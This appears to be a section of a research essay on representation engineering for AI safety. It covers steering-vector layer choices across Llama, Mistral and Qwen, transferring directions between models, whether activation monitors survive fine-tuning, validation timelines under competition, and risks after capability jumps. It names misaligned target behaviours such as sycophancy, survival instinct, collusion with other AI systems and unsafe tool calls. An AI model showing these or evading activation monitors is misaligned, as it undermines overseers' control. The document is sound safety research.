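Raj computed directions for each model separately and had to choose the layers that way too. The table shows the best layer, counting from zero, for five of the seven behaviours. Qwen has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
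| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Short-term reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Cooperation with other AI systems | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the best layer for refusal stayed the same and the best layer for sycophancy moved by four layers, so a developer could have found all the new layers by searching close to the old ones. That would not have worked for Qwen. Most of the best layers in the other models are about 42 per cent of the way through, which corresponds to layer 11 in Qwen, but Qwen's best layers are six to eight layers later. An error of that size probably matters, because Raj found that steering had most of its effect within a narrow band of layers.

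### Carrying a direction to another model

Developers could save work if directions from an old model still worked in a new one. They usually can't copy a direction unchanged, because the new model may have activations of a different length and will use its dimensions differently. Researchers therefore give both models the same ordinary text and fit a linear map from the activations of model A to those of model B:

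$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

Adding a steering vector $v$ to $h_A$ changes the right-hand side by $Mv$, because the constant $b$ cancels out. So $Mv$ is the corresponding vector for model B, and the researcher can compute it without examples of the behaviour from B.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), Bello, Das and colleagues expect such maps to exist between models that were trained on the same data and split text into the same tokens. They used such a map to steer a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors from a 2-billion-parameter one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports mostly similar effects when vectors from smaller Llama 3 models are used to steer a larger one.

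The average effect can hide large differences, though. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors between two Gemma models to make them answer in other languages. The transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and barely worked for others. It tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

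Bonás and colleagues' experiment is closer to what a safety team would need. They fitted their maps only on harmless requests. A vector from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 then reduced the 70-billion-parameter version's harmful tool calls by 35 points, according to their main judge, and a vector from an 8-billion-parameter Ministral reduced the 14-billion-parameter version's by nearly 8. Across all their interventions, accuracy on ordinary tool use changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points.

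Even so, the carried vectors had no consistent advantage over vectors computed in the larger model. Bonás and colleagues also needed access to the larger model to fit the map and to choose the layer and strength. They chose a layer 84 per cent of the way through the small Llama and one 99 per cent of the way through the large one. Carrying a vector over saves little time, since computing a new one is among the quickest steps. It could be more useful when a new model rarely shows the bad behaviour, which leaves researchers with few examples.

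Directions transfer between model families less reliably for steering than for reading. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They scored probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. If that model's own probe scored 0.90, for example, a transferred one would score about 0.82 to 0.86.

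Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine were inconclusive by the standard Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. They also found that the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So a developer who finds that an old lie detector still works on a new model can't assume that the old honesty vector does too.

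### When the same model changes

Models also change between releases. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, personal data and other targets, then updated the models and ran the same probes again. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC as a large drop. Large drops occurred in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. They occurred in 43 per cent of cases after training with low-rank adapters, and in 54 per cent when the adapter was trained on a quantised model.

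Most of the information was still there. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 cases that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no labels. Reinforcement learning may do more lasting damage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model learned to code by reinforcement learning. Even with the probe retrained at each saved checkpoint of the model, the score fell to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained.

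Some probes keep working for much longer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives evidence that a base model's probes can be reused after the model has been trained on reasoning written by a stronger one. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. One of them, trained after 400,000 steps of pre-training, still scored 0.74 at 2.6 million steps, but another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 over later checkpoints.

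All of these tests of updates concern reading a model's representations, and steering vectors may well stop working sooner. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning by default, and it would be odd to hold steering vectors to a lower standard, since they change what the model does.

### Validation in a race

Weak-to-strong training needs a small enough gap in capability between models, but representation engineering needs a long enough gap in time. If $t_n$ is the date on which the $n$th model becomes available and $T$ is the time a developer needs to fit and test the intervention, the work is finished before the next model arrives only if

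$$t_{n+1} - t_n \ge T$$

Competition can shorten the available time further. If a new model would lead its rivals for eight weeks before one overtook it, each week of validation before release would shorten that lead by a week, even if the developer's own next model was more than eight weeks away.

The automated part of the work would fit easily into eight weeks. To measure lost capability, for example, Raj tested eight strengths for each of seven behaviours on 4,418 exam questions per model. A 7-billion-parameter model could produce the roughly 250,000 answers this requires in a few hours on one GPU. A frontier model would need far more computation, but its developer could divide the work among many machines.

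It is harder to speed up work that people have to do, such as reading free-form answers, inventing new jailbreaks, and finding out why an intervention failed before trying another. When a task takes an agent days, testing the agent on it also takes at least that long. Nobody seems to have published how long a full validation of a steered frontier model takes, so it is unclear whether eight weeks would be ample or far too short.

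Independent research is slower than that. Raj's paper appeared in November 2026, but the newest model in it was about two years old. By the time outsiders have measured the side effects of steering one model, developers have moved on to others. Those side effects vary too much between models for old results to be a safe guide, so developers have to rely mostly on their own tests.

### What a sudden jump could break

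If a jump came from a new architecture, the recipe itself might need to change. So far it has transferred well to other kinds of model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that transcribe speech. Steering reduced the word error rate on one set of recordings from 4.18 to 3.75 per cent, while a random vector made transcription worse. Both kinds of model still have layers that pass activations along, so researchers could reuse most of the procedure. Raj did not test mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. In those models, a steering vector might change which components a token goes through, as well as what they compute.

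A future model might also do more of its reasoning in its activations, without writing it out. This would hurt methods that monitor written reasoning more than representation engineering, which reads activations anyway. But without the text, researchers would find it harder to tell which activations belonged to a dishonest step, or where the reasoning went wrong if steering led to a wrong answer.

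Long agent runs raise a different problem, because developers usually choose the steering strength on short tasks. Bonás and colleagues chose settings on single requests, then applied them to 400 simulated tasks in which the model acted and received feedback. The share of runs with unsafe actions fell from 59.5 to 41.5 per cent for the smaller Llama, but there was no statistically clear reduction for Ministral. Steering can evidently carry over to longer tasks, but it was far from an adequate safeguard here.

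A jump could be most harmful if the new model used concepts for which people can't write contrast pairs. With gradual progress, researchers might first find such a concept in an intermediate model, in a form they could still recognise. After a jump, they wouldn't have that model, and directions carried over from an older, smaller model by a linear map wouldn't replace it, because they can't span more dimensions than the smaller model has. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific concepts, which a carried direction would be most likely to miss.

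The developer also has the new model for some time before finding its directions, and the developer's engineers may already be using it to write code or run experiments. Representation engineering needs no supervisor because it is applied after the capabilities exist, so the model is always capable before it is steered. When progress is gradual, the unsteered model is only slightly more dangerous than one the developer already knows, but after a jump it may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Computing directions at checkpoints during training would shorten this period, but a checkpoint from before the jump would be little help in choosing the steering strength needed after it.

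Dung and Mai are largely right in principle about jumps, provided that people can still write the examples and judge the results. They are wrong about speed when a developer has to use the method in a race, because each new model needs its own validation and waiting for it takes time. A two-week delay would use up a quarter of an eight-week lead, and a larger share if releases came faster. Dung and Mai's table lists speed and the safety tax in separate columns, but faster progress increases the safety tax for the same work.
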